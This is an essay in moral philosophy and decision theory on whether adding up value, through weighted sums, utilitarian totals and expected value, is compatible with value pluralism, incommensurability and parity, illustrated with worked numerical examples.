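# Can adding up value capture plural human values?

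## What does it mean to add up value?

Many of the best-known methods for comparing outcomes in ethics and economics work by addition. They divide an outcome into parts, assign each part a number and sum the numbers. Utilitarians do this with the wellbeing of individual people, and economists do something close to it when they weigh a policy's costs against its benefits. Value pluralists, who think that there are several basic values, have long been suspicious of this practice. Friendship and liberty do not seem to be amounts of the same thing, and a good life may be more than a collection of good hours. How far these doubts apply depends on what adding up value commits us to, which is easiest to see in a small numerical example.

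Suppose someone wants to know whether life is better in one town or another, and divides what matters into health, friendship and liberty. They score each town on all three, from 0 for the worst town in the country to 100 for the best. Then they give each of the three a weight, multiply each score by its weight, and add up the results for each town.

| | Health | Friendship | Liberty | Weighted total |
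|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Town A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 64 |
| Town B | 50 | 70 | 70 | 60 |

Town A's total is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 64, which is four points higher than Town B's.

Government analysts use nearly the same method. In the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a guide for civil servants who rank policy options, the best option on each criterion scores 100, the worst scores 0, and the weighted totals determine the ranking.

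The result depends heavily on the weights, which are exchange rates between values. Here, three points of health are worth five points of friendship. If a tenth of the total weight moved from health to friendship, Town B would win, 62 to 60. The UK government tells its analysts not to treat a weight as simply the importance of a value. The weight has to reflect how much the difference between the worst and best scores matters. Safety matters a great deal in a family car, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, safety should get a low weight in choosing among them. Likewise, if the least free town in the country were almost as free as the freest, liberty would deserve little weight in this comparison, however important it is in general.

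The division can go wrong too. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a flat-hunter gives a small central flat +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for cost, and a larger suburban flat −2, +3 and −1. The suburban flat wins, 0 to −2. The flat-hunter then adds two lines, one for the commute and one for how early they have to get up, and on each gives the central flat +1 and the suburban flat −1. The central flat now wins, 0 to −2, though neither flat has changed, because the flat-hunter has counted location again under other names.

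In general terms, a *value function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It is *additive* when the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its components:

V(x₁, x₂, x₃) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃)

Here x₁ is the level of health and v₁, which includes the weight, is the rule that turns health into value, and likewise for the other two. The rules need not be straight lines. Schwarz points out in *Is value additive?* that a component can have diminishing returns and the total can still be a sum. The first doctor in a town may do far more good than the fiftieth, and v₁ can flatten out to reflect this. But additivity does not allow v₁ to change with x₂, as it would if a given gain in health were worth more to people who have friends.

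### Four places where theories add

The towns illustrate a sum across kinds of value. Philosophers also add up value across people, the moments of a life, and the ways things might turn out. According to the University of Oxford's profile of the philosopher John Broome, his *Weighing Goods* (1991) locates goods in these last three "dimensions": time, people and states of nature. A single analysis can divide value in several of these ways at once. In *Expected Utility Analysis*, Weirich (2009) divides the social utility of a new safety standard among the people it affects and among their goals, and also among the possible outcomes when the result is uncertain.

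The utilitarian sum adds up wellbeing across people. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, writes it as W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, where each u is one person's wellbeing. Two weaker principles usually accompany it. Under *Pareto*, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one, so wellbeings of (5, 5, 8) are better than (5, 5, 7). Under *Anonymity*, two outcomes with the same number of people at each level of wellbeing are equally good, so (5, 5, 8) is exactly as good as (8, 5, 5).

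Most people find both principles hard to deny, and the plain sum satisfies them, but they are far from establishing it because other rules satisfy them too. One such rule scores an outcome by total wellbeing minus half the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person. It satisfies both principles, since a gain to the best-off person still adds more to the total than the wider gap subtracts. Yet it ranks (4, 4, 3) above (9, 1, 2), by 10.5 to 8, while the plain sum ranks (9, 1, 2) higher, by 12 to 11. Justifying the sum therefore takes a further argument, and the best-known one is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which a later section discusses.

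Adding up value seems less controversial within a single life. Going to the dentist is unpleasant today but prevents worse pain later, and hardly anyone objects to that trade. The utilitarianism.net essay on the *separateness of persons* starts from this agreement and describes utilitarians as going further by trading harms and benefits between lives in the same way. Critics reply that this ignores the boundaries between people, because the patient who suffers at the dentist's is also the one who benefits, while someone who is harmed for the sake of others may get nothing back.

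Adding up wellbeing over moments also has problems, because the sum ignores the order in which the moments come. If someone's pleasure over four days is 1, 10, −1 and 2, the total is 12 in any order. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, lists reasons to care about the order. A life that improves may be better than one that declines through the same levels, and years of work towards becoming an astronaut may be worth more if the person then becomes one. Garrett Cullity, in a review of Broome's *Weighing Lives*, gives the example of Nelson Mandela, whose wellbeing on Robben Island was low but whose life as a whole seems better because he triumphed over that adversity. Broome could reply that the eventual success of a project can make its earlier stages good for a person at the time. Cullity finds this hard to accept about imprisonment. He adds that it makes the value of the moments depend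 on the value of the whole life, which was supposed to be calculated from them. That seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to work out the value of a life by adding up its moments.

The usual way to add up value across chances is to calculate *expected value*, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If Town A has a one-in-four chance of a flood that would cut its value from 64 to 20, its expected value is 0.75 × 64 + 0.25 × 20, or 53. This is an odd sort of sum, because only one of the outcomes will happen. Ranking options by expected value also implies that risk to what is good is neither good nor bad in itself, an assumption that Broome calls Bernoulli's Hypothesis after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. Suppose the goodness of a day is the number of hours spent on deep philosophical problems.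 Then one hour for certain is as good as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome thinks this is intuitively unattractive, since the certain hour may well be better.

Decision theory does not by itself show that goodness can be added up, though many economists have thought it does. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, there are numbers, called utilities, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is a sum of utilities weighted by probability. It takes a separate argument to show that these numbers measure how good things are for the person. As Kenneth Arrow observed in 1951, one could square all the utilities and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers.

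So each of the four sums needs its own defence, and a person can coherently accept one and reject another. An egalitarian might add up the days of a life but refuse to add up lives. Conversely, Nebel says it is unclear why adding across people should depend on the much-disputed claim that wellbeing adds up over time. Broome is more confident in some sums than in others. Cullity reports that Broome argues at length for the sum over people in *Weighing Lives* but offers the sum over times only as a "default theory".

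### What the numbers have to mean

Whether the sum of two numbers means anything depends on the kind of scale they come from. The standard classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, which the psychologist Stevens (1946) wrote after a British committee had spent seven years failing to agree on whether human sensation can be measured. Stevens sorted scales by how the numbers can be changed without losing information, and three of the types matter here.

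An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness puts gypsum at 2, topaz at 8 and diamond at 10, but, as Nebel remarks, the hardness of diamond is not the sum of the other two. An *interval* scale also fixes the relative size of differences. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 30 degrees is twice the step from 10 to 20, but 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30, because the zero is a convention. A *ratio* scale, such as metres or kilograms, also has a natural zero, so one thing can be twice as long or as heavy as another. Economists call a measure *cardinal* when it fixes the relative size of differences, so interval and ratio scales are both cardinal.

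The example of the towns shows why a ranking is not enough to calculate a sum. Suppose all we know about health is that Town A is healthier. Then health scores of 60 and 50 fit as well as 80 and 50, since the order is the same. But with the new scores, Town A's total falls to 54, below Town B's. The result depends on the size of the gap between the health scores, which an ordinal scale doesn't record.

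Interval scales remove the problem for this comparison. Adding ten to both health scores makes the totals 69 and 65, still four points apart. The choice of zero makes no difference as long as both options have the same list of components, but it can change the ranking when the number of components varies. For example, three people at wellbeing 10 have a sum of 30 and five people at 7 have a sum of 35, so the larger group ranks higher. If the zero moves up by five, the same lives score 5 and 2, the sums become 15 and 10, and the smaller group ranks higher. The *total view*, on which one population is better than another when its sum of wellbeing is greater, therefore needs a zero that is more than a convention.

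Nebel doubts that a true zero for wellbeing is easy to find. Length has a true zero because there is a natural way to combine lengths, laying rods end to end, which behaves like addition. Wellbeing needs a similar way of combining. One candidate is to join stretches of life one after another, but that makes their order irrelevant. Another is to combine two populations and measure the goodness of the result, as we measure the length of the joined rods. That works only if the goodness of a population is the sum of the goodness of its lives. This is the total view itself, so people who reject it could not use this method to explain what a sum of wellbeing is. Nebel concludes that philosophers cannot take such a sum for granted, though he does not rule it out.

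Some would say that Nebel asks too much. *Three Conceptions of the Measurement of Value* rejects the rods-and-lengths model for value altogether and holds that we measure intrinsic value by differences. Broome's formula for populations fits this view fairly well, because it adds up differences from a chosen level. As Cullity explains, Broome looks for the level of lifetime wellbeing at which adding a person makes things neither better nor worse, then sums the amounts by which each life exceeds it. This sum may be all that a ranking of populations requires, provided that such a level exists and is the same in every context, but both conditions are controversial.

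Adding up different kinds of value is also difficult because the kinds may not have the same type of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, suggest that pleasure might have a ratio scale, the satisfaction of preferences an interval scale, and the contemplation of beauty only an ordinal scale. Scoring the towns from 0 to 100 assumed that all the kinds of value share one type of scale.

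### Four separate questions

Arguments about adding up value often mix different disputes. One is about how many basic values there are. *Monism* is the view that there is one, and that all other values reduce to it. *Pluralism* is the view that there are several, which don't reduce to each other or to some further value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) stresses that the disagreement is about foundational values. Nearly everyone accepts that many different things are good. A monist who thinks pleasure is the only basic value also thinks that knowledge and friendship are good, because they bring pleasure.

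Whether the values share a scale is another matter. The philosopher James Griffin argued that the absence of a single super-value does not rule out a single "super-scale", since people can rank very different goods by their worth to a life. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy wonders whether worth to a life is then a super-value after all.)

Another question is whether each component contributes independently of the rest. G. E. Moore was a monist in the sense that he believed in one property, goodness, which all good things have in some amount. But he held that some wholes are *organic unities*, whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts.

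The last question is whether the total is a sum, which is close to the question about independence but distinct from it. Suppose someone scores towns by multiplying health by liberty, both always above zero. More health is then better at every level of liberty, and more liberty is better at every level of health, even though the formula is a product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking of any two towns. A later section covers when a ranking can be rewritten this way.

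| View | Basic values | Common scale? | Independent contributions? | Is the total a sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total happiness | One | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted sum of health, friendship and liberty | Several | Yes, through the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Average happiness | One | Yes | No, if numbers of people vary | No |
| Moore | One | Yes | No | No |

The second row describes a pluralist who adds, which is a coherent position. The third describes a monist who does not use a total. The utilitarianism.net *Glossary* defines the average view as the view that one outcome is better than another if and only if its average wellbeing is greater. On this view, a newcomer with wellbeing at level 6 improves a town whose average is 5 but worsens a town whose average is 8, so what one life contributes depends on all the others.

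Proving pluralism or monism would therefore not settle whether value can be added up. To reject the weighted sum for the two towns, a pluralist has to show either that health, friendship and liberty have no common scale, or that the value each adds depends on how much there is of the others.

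## Is there one basic value or several?

Monists and pluralists agree that many different things are good, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *non-foundational pluralism*. Monism conflicts only with *foundational pluralism*, the view that there are several basic values. The variety of things people care about therefore does little to refute hedonists, who are monists and hold that pleasure is the one basic value.

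Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, distinguishes monism from pluralism by asking what makes each good thing good. Suppose one person enjoys a sip of coffee and another enjoys finishing a logic proof. The experiences are very different, but a hedonist says both are good for the same reason, that each is a pleasure. The fact that one involved taste is irrelevant to the explanation. A pluralist who counts both pleasure and knowledge as basic values needs two explanations. Inventing a category called "being either pleasure or knowledge" would not make the theory monist, because what makes the coffee good is just that it is pleasant.

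This makes hedonists monists, but other philosophers are harder to place, because "one value" can mean one kind of good thing or one property of goodness that all good things share. G. E. Moore thought that the greatest goods were personal affection and the appreciation of beauty. Ross listed four basic goods: virtue, pleasure, the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, and knowledge. Ross shared Moore's belief in a single property of goodness. Heathwood counts both as pluralists because their lists are long, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Moore as a foundational monist because of the shared property. (It counts Ross as a foundational pluralist, mainly because he also thought that we have several basic duties with nothing in common.)

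Judith Jarvis Thomson also rejected the idea that all good things share a single property of goodness. St Francis was morally good, and chocolate tastes good. If both had the same property, we could ask which had more of it, but in *Goodness and Advice*, Thomson (1999) doubts that anyone can make sense of the question whether St Francis was better than chocolate. Isaiah Berlin, who thought that liberty and equality conflict at the most basic level, is also a foundational pluralist, as are Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker. John Stuart Mill is harder to classify. He ranked intellectual pleasures above bodily ones, which some read as a belief in two basic values, but on Heathwood's test he is probably a monist, since he thought both kinds were good because they are pleasures.

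Ross gives the most direct argument for pluralism. He imagined two universes with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones. If the first is better, something besides pleasure has value. A monist can answer that we have come to treat virtue as good in itself because it so reliably leads to pleasure, and that we carry this habit into a thought experiment where it no longer applies. Heathwood warns monists to be careful with this answer, because the same sort of debunking threatens every intuition about value. It could presumably be used against the intuition that pleasure is good.

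### Regret after the right choice

Williams and Stocker argued for pluralism from what it is like to choose. Someone who buys a large chocolate milkshake instead of a medium one has nothing to regret, because the large one contains everything that the medium one did. But suppose someone spends the day on a beach when they could have discussed philosophy, and that this really was the better day. They have still missed some understanding, and lying in the sun does not supply it. Johnson (1996) reconstructs Stocker's argument from such cases roughly as follows:

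1. After making the right choice, a person can rationally regret not having the lesser good.
2. This regret is rational only if the lesser good had something of value that the greater good lacks.
3. If both goods are of the same kind, the greater good lacks nothing of value that the lesser one had.
4. So there is more than one kind of good.

One possible reply is that we rationally regret having to choose at all. Heathwood points out that this predicts too much regret, since the milkshake buyer also can't have both milkshakes but doesn't mind.

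Hurka (1996) gives a better reply by denying the third premise. Suppose you can give five units of pleasure to A or ten units to B, and pleasure is the only good. If the choice were between five units for B and ten units for B, the five would be part of the ten, as with the milkshakes. Hurka calls this an inclusion case (Hooker 1996). But A's five units are not part of B's ten, so when you rightly choose B, you can regret that A gets nothing without believing in a second value. Hurka thinks our attitudes to goods should be in proportion to how good they are, so your regret should be weaker than your satisfaction. He extends the reply to pleasures at different times and to pleasures that feel different, such as those of eating bagels and discussing philosophy.

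The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, says that A's missing pleasure is not a moral loss. Pleasure is what matters morally to a hedonist, and "pleasure for A" is not a separate value, so you may feel sorry for A but nothing of moral value is missing. Johnson makes a similar objection. If A's pleasure matters because A deserves it as much as B does, then justice is a good as well as pleasure, and if it matters because A is a friend, then friendship is too. Stocker (1996) adds that he could not rationally regret seeing the film *Fargo* at one New York cinema when he would have had exactly the same pleasure at another. A difference in where a pleasure occurs is therefore not enough to justify regret. If a difference in who has it is enough, he thinks that is because each person matters separately, and a theory that recognises this is already pluralist.

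Hurka answers that a theory is monist if it gives a single explanation of the goodness of all good things. A's pleasure would have been good for the same reason as B's. Stocker worries that a theorist could use this definition to make any theory monist, by moving all the differences into the rule that leads from goodness to right action. The theorist might say that pleasure is the only good but that a parent should count their own child's pleasure double. This warning is fair in general, but it doesn't apply to Hurka's example, where the rule is only to choose the larger amount.

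Hurka seems right that something of moral value is missing. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy confuses a kind of value with the particular things that have it. On hedonism, the things that have value are particular pleasures, and A's five units would have been one of them. B's ten units outweigh that pleasure but do not bring it about. The cinema case is different because Stocker gets the same enjoyment from the same film whichever cinema he chooses.

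The hedonist cannot, however, explain a stronger kind of moral loss. Many people would say that A, having missed out, now has some claim to go first next time. A hedonist who cares only about the total cannot explain this claim, since A's earlier bad luck does not make A's next pleasure any larger. To explain it we need something like fairness, and Hurka himself suggests that equality may be a second good alongside pleasure. But then our judgement about fairness supports pluralism, and the regret adds no further support. We could have appealed to that judgement directly, as Ross did with virtue.

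McIntyre (1996) raises a different difficulty. To regret the lesser option, a person has to think it was better in some respect, and it is hard to see what respect a monist could name. Hurka says that it was better for A, but McIntyre suspects that this is a kind of error, because it judges the options on only part of the relevant information. Hurka points out that a pluralist who regrets missing the philosophy discussion because it was better "with respect to knowledge" does the same thing, so the objection gives pluralists no advantage.

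### Love, respect and promotion

Other pluralists start from how we respond to valuable things. We try to bring about more of some of them, but we respect, preserve or love others. Christine Swanton and Elizabeth Anderson both think that monism cannot make sense of this, and their argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, goes something like this:

1. Different valuable things call for different kinds of response.
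2. If there were only one basic value, valuable things would differ in value only by having more or less of it.
3. A difference in amount does not explain why one thing calls for love and another for respect.
4. So there is more than one basic value.

Anderson's example is parental love. Parents who directed their love at an "aggregate child collective" would be ready to sacrifice one child whenever the others gained enough. Good parents instead give each child its due, and Anderson thinks they can do so without ranking the children on a common scale.

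Monists can reply by distinguishing what makes an act right from how a person should decide what to do. Perhaps outcomes are best when parents love each child individually and never think about totals. A hedonist could then endorse Anderson's picture of good parents while still holding that only pleasure ultimately matters. This reply explains why parents should love their children this way, but it treats love as appropriate because it is useful, while most parents would say it is appropriate because of who the child is.

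The example also has a gap, because the conclusion requires values that differ in kind, and two children presumably have the same kind of value. Yet Anderson is surely right that one child does not make up for another. A monist who thought that the dignity of persons was the only basic value could say the same, provided that the right response to dignity is to respect it rather than to produce as much of it as possible. The example is therefore better evidence against adding up value than against monism. Swanton's wider range of responses is more of a problem for monists, but they could still reject the second premise and say that one value calls for different responses in different circumstances. They would then have to explain why it does, and differences in the amount of that value would not be enough to explain it.

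### Can one value do the work of several?

More constructively, monists try to explain apparently plural values by diminishing returns, or *diminishing marginal value*. Suppose someone's first doughnut gives them 8 units of pleasure and each further doughnut gives half as much as the last. However many they eat, the total stays below 16. If a novel gives them 20 units, no number of doughnuts is worth as much to them as the novel. Pleasure is the only value in this example, even though the novel seems to have a higher kind of value.

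This explanation works well for one person at one sitting. It works less well across people, because three people who eat one doughnut each get 24 units between them, which is more than the novel gives. James Griffin doubted that it is always right even within one life. He argued that a well-informed person may prefer a certain amount of one thing to any amount of another, even when the other never becomes boring and each addition is worth as much as the last.

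Monists also appeal to simplicity. One common list of basic goods consists of accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relationships, and a monist can ask why it includes these five and no others. If some feature explains why all five belong, that feature seems to be the one basic value, and without such a feature the pluralist hasn't explained the list. Heathwood replies on behalf of pluralists that we can also ask hedonists why pleasure is the only item on their list, and it isn't clear that they have a better answer.

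Patricia Marino questions whether simplicity should count at all. If there are several values, the true explanation mentions several, and a theory gains nothing by leaving some out. In *Moral Coherence and Principle Pluralism* (2014), she argues that the usual methods for making moral beliefs coherent "stack the deck" against pluralists because they require principles to be few and simple. Brook (1996) makes a similar point about science, where the more complicated of two equally successful theories may be the one whose entities exist. Hurka grants this but says that if two theories agree about everything else, the choice between them is of little moral interest.

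Marino may go too far. Many different theories will fit any set of moral judgements, and without some preference for simpler ones it is hard to see how we would choose between them. But simplicity can only decide between theories that fit our judgements equally well, and monists can't claim that theirs fits as well as pluralism until they have dealt with judgements like Ross's about the two universes.

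Desire-satisfaction theories may be the monist's best option. On these theories, hot baths, doughnuts and knowledge are all good for a person for the same reason, which is that the person wants them. The monist therefore doesn't have to treat knowledge as a means to a pleasant feeling. A person can want each thing for what it is, and their choices will be complicated when their desires are.

People want things that are bad for them, sometimes because they have made a mistake, so Griffin counted only informed desires. He saw the danger that the features of the things desired would then seem to explain much of their value. If an informed person wants to accomplish something because accomplishment gives weight to a life, accomplishment seems to have been valuable already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Value Pluralism* classify this view as foundationally monist, although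 the main entry suggests that it may be pluralist. The answer depends on Heathwood's question: a desire theorist is a monist if they think the desire makes accomplishment good, and probably a pluralist if they think the desire is only a reliable sign that accomplishment is good.

### Weighted sums without a single value

Monists suspect that we couldn't choose rationally if there were several basic values. If there is only one, we can always ask which option has more of it, but if there are several, it seems we can only say that one option is better in this way and the other in that way. The argument can look like a stalemate, with monism explaining our choices and pluralism explaining our values.

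But in making this charge, the monist assumes that we can weigh two considerations only if both are forms of some third thing. Williams called this assumption "utterly baseless". We weigh beauty against cost when we choose a building, though neither is a kind of the other. Stocker suggested that we compare the beach with the philosophy discussion by asking which would make the day better spent. Ruth Chang similarly thinks we compare values by what they contribute to a more comprehensive value that has them as parts.

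Heathwood finds it hard to tell whether such proposals do more than bring back the single value under another name. The answer depends on whether the proposed standard explains why other things are good. A hedonist says that understanding is good because it adds to pleasure. In Stocker's example, the day was well spent because it contained understanding, which doesn't get its value from making the day well spent. A standard like this lets us compare basic values without being more basic than they are.

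The weighted total for the two towns can be read the same way. A pluralist can say that health, friendship and liberty each make a town better in their own right, and that the total only measures how much better they make it together. Brook's example shows that the arithmetic hardly depends on monism. A hedonist might judge that fifteen units of pleasure from bagels and none from philosophy are exactly as good as ten from bagels and five from philosophy. A pluralist who thinks these are two different goods can reach the same judgment by asking how much a person would give up to get each. They would get identical sums and disagree only about why the things they are adding are good.

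## Can different kinds of value be measured on one scale?

Asking how much of one good a person would give up for another only works if the person has an answer. Many people could not say how many years of health would make up for the loss of a close friend, and more thought might not help them. If such questions sometimes have no answer, there may be no correct weights for a weighted sum.

Philosophers often conflate two problems. Values are *incommensurable* when they have no common unit of measurement. Two options are *incomparable* when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces the first idea to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of a square's diagonal relative to its side. The diagonal is still obviously longer. Similarly, someone can know that one good matters more than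 another without having a unit to measure the difference.

Two things can be comparable even if they differ in kind. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang says it is hard to compare Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. But Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, though one composes and the other carves. Chang adds that every comparison is made in some respect, such as creativity or goodness as a career. This respect may be just a list of everything relevant to the choice.

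These examples support Williams's claim that we can weigh beauty against cost without reducing both to some third thing. If beauty can be given a price at all, that price comes from judgements like these.

But Williams's point is not a serious problem for weighted sums. If people could make such judgements about every pair of options, and the judgements were consistent enough with each other, we could work out weights from them and would have a common scale. The bigger problem is that people sometimes cannot make these judgements.

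### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that they do give out uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. It goes like this:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the legal career without it.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
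4. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So the original careers are not equally good, and neither is better.

But perhaps one career is better and we just can't tell which. We would still be unsure if one of them paid slightly more, so premises 1 and 3 would seem true even if they were false. Chang replies with a choice between coffee and tea. If neither tastes better to you, and a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee, it is hard to see what fact about your own tastes you could be missing.

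This seems right about drinks, but we have no such authority over which career is better. For harder cases, Chang imagines a committee comparing the published work of two philosophers. Its members read everything, consult experts around the world and conclude that neither philosopher has shown more talent. Chang thinks they have positive evidence for this conclusion and aren't just uncertain. This example is less convincing, because careful people might reach the same verdict if the question were too hard for them.

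Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on our judgement of any particular pair. Suppose that for some pair of very different careers, say law and music, one extra dollar of salary could never turn the worse career into the better one. Law is better than music at a high enough salary and worse at a low enough one, so at some salary in between it is neither. If the careers were equally good at that salary, law would be worse with fifty cents less and better with fifty cents more. One dollar would then turn the worse career into the better one, which contradicts the supposition, so the careers aren't equally good either.

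This version looks a lot like a sorites, the kind of paradox in which we agree that one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not, and then conclude that everyone is bald. Chang sees the resemblance but denies that the argument is a sorites. Whether Chang is right depends on how we interpret the hard cases.

### Incomparability, parity or vagueness?

Raz accepted the argument and concluded that the careers are incomparable. Chang thinks this conclusion is premature, because there might be a fourth way for two things to compare, besides one being better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other. Chang calls this being *on a par*.

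Chang argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal, in which case she calls them "on a par". She imagines a line of sculptors from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in one respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, and Chang says a small change in one respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. So Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they aren't equally creative, Chang concludes that they must be on a par.

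The principle about small changes has exceptions, as Chang admits. Suppose your wellbeing and mine are (10, 9) in one outcome and (9, 10) in another, and nobody can compare your gains with my losses. We might then rank outcomes only by the Pareto principle, which doesn't rank this pair. But if we raise your 9 to 10, the second outcome becomes (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so a small change in one respect has made the outcomes comparable. Chang therefore restricts the principle to cases where we can balance the respects against each other. But people who believe in incomparability will say that the hard cases are those where we can't. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that the argument also relies on the vagueness of "comparable".

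In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, John Broome explains all the hard cases as vagueness. He starts with colours. Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, and bluish purple definitely isn't, but some colours in between are borderline. We could make "redder" precise in many ways, which philosophers call *sharpenings*, and a claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. Broome thinks "better" works the same way. On each sharpening, the legal career is better than the musical one, worse or equally good, but which of these is true depends on the sharpening.

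If so, the small-improvement argument fails at its first premise. That premise requires that law is definitely *not* better than music, but our hesitation shows only that law is not *definitely* better.

Broome once had a bolder argument, based on the collapsing principle. According to this principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it isn't definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Where the principle holds, no option can be definitely neither better than, worse than nor equal to another. Broome now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who says he prefers large countries to all others as holiday destinations and otherwise doesn't mind. China is large, Ireland isn't and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it isn't definite that France is not better than Ireland. By the principle, France is then definitely better,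 which could only be true if France were definitely large. The same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction.

Broome considers Elson's example contrived and thinks the collapsing principle may hold in ordinary cases. But the principle can no longer rule out incomparability in general. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, sets out a formal model that allows both incomparability and vagueness. Elson accepts the vagueness view and defends it without the collapsing principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

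Broome has a more modest argument that seems better. As the lawyer's salary rises through the unclear range, the case for law should get gradually stronger. Vagueness explains this, because law is better on more and more of the ways of making "better" precise. If the careers are simply incomparable throughout the range, a rise of ten thousand dollars seems not to change the comparison. Broome admits that believers in incomparability might find another way to explain the gradual change. Still, "better" is surely vague to some extent, and it isn't obvious that we need anything more mysterious to explain the hard cases.

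### A set of weightings

All three views can use much the same mathematics. We give each value a range of weights instead of a single weight, and we say that one option is better than another only if it has the higher total on every weighting in the range.

Suppose we score careers for security and creativity. A legal career, A, scores 6 for security and 2 for creativity, while a musical career, B, scores 2 for security and 6 for creativity. A+ is the legal career with a raise, which increases its security score to 6.5. The weight on security, w, can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the weight on creativity is 1 − w.

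| Weight on security | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.25 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 |

A+ beats A on every weighting, by half of w. But A beats B only when w is above 0.5, and A+ beats B only when w is above about 0.47. So neither version of the legal career is ranked against the musical one, and the small improvement doesn't change that, just as in Raz's example. But if a larger improvement raised the legal career's security score above 8, it would beat B on every weighting.

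We need to compare the options one weighting at a time. If we gave each option only its range of totals, A would run from 3.6 to 4.4 and A+ from 3.8 to 4.7. The ranges overlap, so we could no longer tell that A+ is better. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each item an interval of values cannot represent parity.

On Broome's view, the weightings are sharpenings of "better". Raz could say that they are equally legitimate ways of valuing a career, and that two careers are incomparable when the weightings rank them differently. Chang could say that such careers are on a par. As the range of weightings widens, we can rank fewer pairs of careers. If w could be anything from 0 to 1, we could rank one career above another only when it was at least as good on both counts.

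The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory of choice from a similar idea. According to London and Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), Levi thought people may lack a single set of weights because they haven't had time to reconcile their values, or because no unique trade-off exists. London and Mohseni add that some moral theories forbid the trade-off even where it is possible, as Kantians forbid putting a price on persons. In Levi's theory, a person considers all the ways of weighting their values, keeps the options that remain admissible, and uses further values to choose among them.

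The model also gives a clear answer to Caspar Hare's puzzle about risk. Let B+ be the musical career with a small improvement in creativity, at (2, 6.5). The first gamble gives you A+ if a coin lands heads and B+ if it lands tails. The second gives you B on heads and A on tails. However the coin lands, the two results are unranked, so it is hard to say why the first gamble is better. But its expected value is higher by a quarter of a point on every weighting. Hare thinks we should take the first gamble, which seems sensible, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports that philosophers still disagree.

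The exact limits of 0.4 and 0.6 are questionable, since a person who can't give one precise weight is unlikely to have two precise limits. But each weighting in the range still gives a weighted sum, so a pluralist can reject a single scale and still add up values.

### Values that cannot be outweighed

Some people think a single scale fails for the opposite reason, that the comparison is too clear. Mill, for example, thought intellectual pleasures can outrank any quantity of bodily ones. Griffin distinguished two such claims. One value *trumps* another if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other. There is a *discontinuity* if a large enough amount of the first is better than any amount of the second, but smaller amounts are not. In Chang's example, the use of one's limbs trumps chocolate if even the use of a little finger is worth more than any quantity of chocolate.

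These claims conflict with the *Archimedean condition*, which requires that for any two positive values a and b, however small a and however large b, some whole number n makes n × a greater than b. Ordinary numbers satisfy this condition. So if each chocolate adds the same positive value, and the use of a finger has a finite value, some number of chocolates must be worth more than the use of the finger.

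One solution is to say that chocolate has diminishing returns with a ceiling, as doughnuts did in the earlier example, so the value function can remain an ordinary sum. But Griffin doubted that this is always the right explanation. Without diminishing returns, we would need two numbers for each option and would have to rank options the way a dictionary orders words, looking at the second number only when the first numbers are tied.

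Trumping is very hard to believe in ordinary choices. Chang describes a doctor who could spend twenty hours a day saving lives but works sixteen and uses some of the remaining time for good meals. If life trumped the pleasures of food, this would be a mistake, and it doesn't seem to be one. The problem is worse when risk is involved. Driving to a chocolate shop carries some tiny chance of losing a finger, so a dictionary ordering that put bodily safety above pleasure would imply that nobody should ever go just for the chocolate.

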